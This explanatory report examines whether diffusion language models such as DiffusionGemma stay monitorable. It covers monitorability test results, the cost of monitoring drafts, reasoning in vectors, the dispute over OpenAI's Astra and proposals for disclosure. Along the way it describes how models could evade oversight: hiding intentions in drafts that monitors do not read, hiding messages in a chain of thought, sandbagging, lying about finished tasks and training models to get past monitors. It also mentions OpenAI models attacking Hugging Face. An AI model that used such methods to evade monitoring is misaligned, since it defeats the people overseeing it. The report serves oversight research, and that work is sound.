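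In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested directly whether a model's final answer depends on its written steps. They took correct solutions by Gemma 2, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The error led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The errors on GSM8K were changed numbers or operators, while those on the other two sets were misleading statements, but errors still led to wrong answers more often on hard tasks than on easy ones when Jia and Mu used the same kind of error for both.

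Even when a model's answer depends on the text it generates, that text can leave out other things that influenced the answer. Jia and Mu cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that had used a hint reported doing so less than 20% of the time.

Diffusion therefore did not introduce post-hoc reasoning. Whether it makes such reasoning more common is unknown, because the replication team reports no matching measurements for Gemma 4. An early answer is easier to detect in a diffusion model, where it appears as an ordinary token in the intermediate predictions and can be read if those predictions are saved. To detect an autoregressive model's early decision, researchers have to train a probe or cut the reasoning short and make the model answer. The finished text does not show an early decision in either kind of model.

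### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

Faithfulness is how closely the written reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a given reader can use the output to detect some property of the model's behaviour, such as reliance on a hint. A chain of thought could misrepresent how the model worked and still help a monitor detect such a property.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats faithfulness as a condition for monitorability. On this view, reasoning is useful for monitoring only if information about the answer passes through it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that researchers have to test each property separately.

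In one of their two case studies, on security flaws in code, they found a direction in a reasoning model's internal vectors linked to its written claim that it had found a flaw. Removing that direction changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is some evidence that the stated step played a part in the answer. Yet a jury of three language models could not judge the analyses reliably, even when given the reference answer. It chose the right label 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have scored 53%.

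In the other study, a monitor could detect when a hint from a supposed authority had changed the model's answer. A rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so this result doesn't show that the reasoning helped the monitor. Seven analyses of the network failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

The first study's evidence of faithfulness is thin, and the second study's failure to find a mechanism does not mean the reasoning was unfaithful. Still, the distinction holds and matters for diffusion models. DiffusionGemma writes out of order, which weakens the case that its text records how it reached the answer but leaves open whether a monitor can use that text.

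### Testing monitorability

To find out, Engels and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 through the open-source part of a suite that Guan and colleagues had introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). The suite has three types of test:

| Type | What the monitor has to find | Datasets available | Used in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change to the prompt, such as an added hint, affected the model's reasoning | 9 | 4 |
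| Process | A theorem or other step that every correct solution needs | 2 | 2 |
| Outcome-property | Signs of behaviour that the result gives away, such as passing the tests of an impossible coding task | 1 | 0 |

In a typical intervention test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice science question and check whether it changes the model's answers. A monitor reads the chain of thought and the reply and has to infer the hint's influence from them. One version writes the hint in cipher. Another adds the user's opinion that the person in a story behaved badly, to see whether the model goes along with it.

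The score is called G-mean², which by its standard definition is

G-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags 80% of the cases with the property and clears 90% of those without it scores 0.72. One that flags every case scores zero because it clears none.

DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were similarly monitorable. The monitor had access to only the finished text, so this suggests that writing out of order did not remove the information these tests check for.

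Half of the 12 datasets were unusable. On five of the intervention sets, at least one of the models responded too little to the change in the prompt for the monitor to have enough to detect. These included the test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately answers wrongly to hide what it knows. The sixth unusable set was the only outcome-property set, which removes an image and checks whether the model lies about having completed a task that required it. DiffusionGemma never lied on this task, so the comparison doesn't test whether a monitor would catch it in this kind of deception.

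The process tests also can't detect post-hoc reasoning, because they measure only whether useful information appears in the text. If a solution needs a certain theorem, the monitor succeeds whenever the text names or applies it, even if the model added it after settling the answer.

DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 on every test. Engels and colleagues could not make the lengths equal, because developers cannot set a reasoning budget for either model. Guan and colleagues had found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so the shorter chains probably lowered DiffusionGemma's score somewhat.

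DiffusionGemma probably did better on these monitorability tests because its outputs ran over many canvases, which it writes strictly in order. Over such a length it behaves much like an autoregressive model whose steps are 256 tokens long. The corrected answer, the vanished 3 and the smeared sentences all arose within a single canvas, and the tests provide little evidence about monitorability at that scale. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that it could be much lower there and call for tests in which the model has to finish its reasoning in fewer than 256 tokens. The lack of evidence would matter more if developers made canvases large enough to hold a whole chain of thought.

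## What would developers and overseers have to do differently?

A monitor can read an autoregressive model's chain of thought as it appears and stop the model mid-sentence. With DiffusionGemma, the monitor has to wait for a finished canvas or read drafts that may still change. The wait is short, about 0.16 seconds per canvas on an H100. If the canvas contains an action, such as a command to run, the developer's software can hold it until the monitor has finished. But the finished canvas doesn't include tokens that the model used and then overwrote, such as the 3 it replaced with "Gold".

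### Reading the drafts

Engels and colleagues suggest giving the monitor the most likely tokens from every denoising step. They think this might make diffusion models easier to monitor than comparable autoregressive ones, but they have not tested it. They expect the monitor's prompts would become much longer and more expensive. They also expect to have missed other practical problems, because they never ran a monitor in production.

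A canvas that takes 12 steps produces 12 drafts of 256 tokens each, so the monitor has to read at least 12 times as much text. At that rate, it would read roughly 49,000 tokens instead of 4,000 for an average answer in thinking mode, which fills 16 canvases.

| What the monitor reads | Tokens per canvas at 12 steps | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The finished canvas | 256 | Tested on answers that span many canvases |
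| Every draft, one token per position | 3,072 | Proposed |
| Every draft, eight tokens per position | 24,576 | Proposed |

DiffusionGemma computes each position about 12 times, so a monitor of the same size that read every draft once would do about as much computation as the model. The ratio is about the same when a monitor reads the text of an autoregressive model its own size.

Most of the drafts repeat each other, and Engels and colleagues suggest filtering out duplicates and tokens that resemble the final text. DiffusionGemma rarely changes a token it has accepted, so a log of accepted tokens and later changes would probably be only a little longer than the finished text. However, such a log would miss alternatives that existed only in the self-conditioning matrix S, such as the second palindrome before it displaced the first. Filtering by similarity is also risky because words with opposite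 meanings often have similar vectors, so a filter might discard a change from "allowed" to "forbidden".

Drafts could also cause false alarms. An early draft of "I will not delete the logs" may be missing the "not". A monitor would have to learn which early guesses are worth flagging. Nobody has published error rates for this kind of monitoring on DiffusionGemma.

Developers would also have to avoid training on what the monitor finds. As Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI tries not to supervise its models' chains of thought, so that training gives them no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. OpenAI also hid its first reasoning model's chains of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make them presentable. If a developer punished a model for suspicious drafts, the model could likewise learn to keep the suspicious content where the monitor does not read.

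### Reading and changing internal vectors

A monitor can work from a model's internal vectors instead of its text. *D²-Monitor* (2026) describes a linear probe that does this in a diffusion model to judge whether a prompt is safe. For each prompt, one layer of the model produces a block of D × L × S numbers, where D is the length of each vector, L the number of positions and S here the number of denoising steps. The probe takes little enough compute to run all the time. But its labels record whether the request is safe, and a model can plan something harmful in response to a harmless request.

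Developers can also intervene before a canvas is finished. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes a defence that steers the model's internal vectors during denoising and turns tokens back into blanks when they seem unsafe. It cites an attack in which Yamabe and Sakuma steered the whole response by inserting harmful tokens partway through generation. A filter that checks only the prompt would not detect this.

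Probes detect concepts that researchers chose in advance. Tools that translate vectors into ordinary language could reveal things nobody thought to look for. A natural language autoencoder, for example, trains one network to describe a vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Another such tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to explain another model's vectors. Engels and colleagues propose applying natural language autoencoders to DiffusionGemma's vectors before its tokens settle, or to a whole canvas at once.

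Developers and overseers would also need to check these translations. Engels and colleagues warn that labelling a translated vector "interpretable" is riskier than reading a chain of thought, because deceptive reasoning is more likely to be mistaken for harmless reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues do not count the output of a strongly optimised natural language autoencoder as readable text, because its words may have become a code for the vector.

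### Will the strongest models stop reasoning in text?

How urgently overseers need these tools depends on what the most capable models do. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (Arike, 2025) collects arguments for and against a shift to "neuralese", or long reasoning in vectors that people cannot read. Arike sets the threshold at 10,000 large operations in a row, such as matrix multiplications, without a readable step. Qwen3-235B, an autoregressive model with 94 layers, performs about 470 per pass. If nobody could read what a diffusion model of the same depth passed between denoising steps, it would cross the threshold at its 22nd step on a canvas.

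The best-known argument for a shift is that choosing a token discards most of what the model has just computed. But Arike notes that the discarded information may be mostly superfluous. Reasoning in separate words may also be more reliable, because small errors do not build up as they can in continuous vectors.

Training budgets are another reason to expect a shift. When a model passes vectors from one position to the next, training can't process all positions of a text at once, which makes pretraining on trillions of tokens much less efficient. This disadvantage mostly disappears in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate its answers step by step anyway. Companies used to use about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for later training, but xAI implied in its announcement of Grok 4 that it had used roughly equal amounts for each.

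Nearly all available training text spells out reasoning in words, and no comparable collection of vector reasoning exists. A developer would therefore have to retrain a model that already reasons well in language, and might gain too little to justify the cost. The model would also have to translate its internal concepts back into words to write essays and code for people. Researchers have known since the 1990s that long recurrent chains make training unstable, and the designs that Arike reviewed had not worked at large scale.

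Companies rarely train a model for more than about six months, because they want to use the latest chips and methods. If each pass takes longer, the model trains on fewer batches of data in that time, and larger batches compensate only up to a point.

Several of these obstacles are smaller for diffusion models, which learn from ordinary text and can start from a finished autoregressive model. They also offer speed, unlike latent reasoners that still work one step at a time. But the growing share of reinforcement learning in training does not clearly favour diffusion, because the standard methods are harder to apply to it. For now, diffusion's lower accuracy and its smaller speed advantage on busy servers probably limit its use at the frontier more than concerns about oversight do.

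Readable reasoning also has commercial value. Customers use it to fix their prompts, and developers use it to detect misuse and find a model's weaknesses. But Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, points out that hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy by training on it. A company can get the same protection by keeping the text private, as OpenAI does, while still being able to read it.

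In the discussion under Arike's post, one reader predicts that every company would adopt vector reasoning if it made models meaningfully more capable. Arike agrees and expects the decision to depend on efficiency. The same reader argues that continual learning, in which a model keeps updating itself during use, would let unreadable information build up even in a model that reasons in text. Arike replies that a plan too complex for one pass would still have to appear in the text, however the model learned the facts behind it.

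### What OpenAI has said about Astra

The first public dispute over such a change at the frontier was about a looped model rather than a diffusion model. At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra runs part of its network repeatedly before writing each token. According to Kahn, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called it "potentially reckless". He noted that reading the models' chains of thought had been one of the only ways to work out what happened in July, when OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. After a similar incident with a diffusion model, investigators could read the model's drafts only if the developer had saved them.

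Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI's effects, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard with detailed technical specifications, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

Pachocki responded on X that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Arike's *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes the post, in which he says he wants "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Pachocki also promised more details of the architecture. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, adds that reusing layers does not in itself remove the chain of thought. A looped model may need to write out less of its reasoning, though the same may be true of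 a larger ordinary model.

Arike finds the statement reassuring but sees gaps in it. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, pointed out that it would also be true if the number of loops were a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked whether a small amount of further training would let Astra use many more loops, and whether its ability to reason without writing had jumped. Diffusion models have such a dial too. The researchers who replicated part of the DiffusionGemma study raised its limit from 48 steps to 96 without retraining it. If the states between steps were unreadable, the worst-case depth would rise from 28.6 to about 57 times Gemma 4's. (Google DeepMind found little gain in quality beyond 48 steps, so this dial may not be very useful.)

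A factor of two in depth may also matter more than it sounds. Arike cites experiments suggesting that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can complete tasks twice as long without a chain of thought, where length is the time a person would need. If that held for Astra, twice the depth would mean tasks about six times as long. However, Arike is not confident in the figure and expects repeating the same layers to help less than adding new ones. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks without a chain of thought, compared with four for the earlier GPT-5.5. This clear improvement could come from better training or a larger network instead of loops.

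Pachocki's essay, published a few days after the post, is less reassuring. He writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing", for reasons unrelated to loops. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. These causes would affect diffusion models too, so keeping a readable architecture would not be enough to preserve monitoring. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitors with ones that have direct access to the network's internals.

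### Proposals for disclosure

AI companies have already endorsed a general preference for readable reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published an issue brief on chain-of-thought monitorability that recommends architectures that need a chain of thought for long serial reasoning, at least until researchers can learn as much by other means. It also recommends that developers publish monitorability scores once standard tests exist. But the preference applies only "all else equal", and the brief says other considerations may override it.

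Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks for more specific commitments. Companies would regularly report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The reports would include internal prototypes, because a company can abandon a design more easily early on. Outside evaluators would verify the figures but would not need to see the architecture, since interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough. Companies could report each depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, which would avoid some of the confusion over how to count operations.

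Depth is only a proxy, so Redwood Research suggests a second measure based on capability. If a new design raised a model's score on tasks done without a chain of thought much more than its overall score, that would suggest the design mainly helps the model reason without showing its reasoning. Companies would also report whether their agents exchange vectors, since sharing stored keys and values could let agents communicate in a form people can't read while adding little depth.

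The proposal also asks companies to share evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months, and to let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. In one type of test, a model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and a red team tries to get it to complete the side task without a monitor noticing. The team might start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to evade the monitor, because a model that is only prompted might hide its ability to do so.

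Finally, each company would publish a policy on which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that a design is safe, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood Research accepts that this would reveal some intellectual property but argues that the public interest justifies it.

In their summary of the DiffusionGemma study, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind also call on developers to run transparency audits of new architectures that do more of their computation in vectors, and they offer their own study as an example. Much of that study, including the depth calculation and the monitorability tests, would transfer to other designs. However, the audit was done by the company that built the model, after the model was finished. Redwood Research's proposal adds outside review, and the depth measure of Sheffield and colleagues can inform a decision before training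 starts. Sheffield and colleagues also want companies to disclose when they train a model on the output of a deeper one, because the shallower model could learn skills such as hiding messages in its chain of thought.

Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute objects to relying on depth limits. Arike quotes him as saying that, according to circuit complexity experts, a limit has to be very low to rule out much, and that a depth in the hundreds (of layers, as Arike reads him) is "a fake bound". The parity example shows why a high limit rules out little, since ten well-organised rounds can replace more than a thousand sequential steps. A 30-layer diffusion model that takes 12 steps per canvas applies 360 layers in a row, so if its intermediate states were unreadable, the limit set by the end of the canvas would offer little protection by Irving's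 standard.

Behavioural tests have the opposite problem, because a model can pass them and still be able to hide its reasoning. A contributor to the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues that relying on such tests alone will overestimate safety, and suggests that commitments should cover architecture as well as test results. DiffusionGemma shows why both are needed. It matched Gemma 4 in the monitorability tests, but the results provide little evidence about reasoning within one canvas.

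Without regular reporting, outsiders might not notice a gradual loss of oversight. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at UK AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups. In its summary of the report, UK AISI warns that reasoning in hidden states would severely weaken current monitoring, and that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because many of the relevant properties are not routinely tracked.

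Redwood Research's capability threshold would probably exempt DiffusionGemma, which is less accurate than the open model it came from. The exemption makes sense for limiting immediate danger, but diffusion developers could then settle on larger canvases or less readable links between steps before their models became strong enough to require a report. For a stronger diffusion model, a useful report would include more than a single depth figure. It would also give the canvas size, the usual and maximum number of steps, what passes between steps, and whether the company keeps the drafts.
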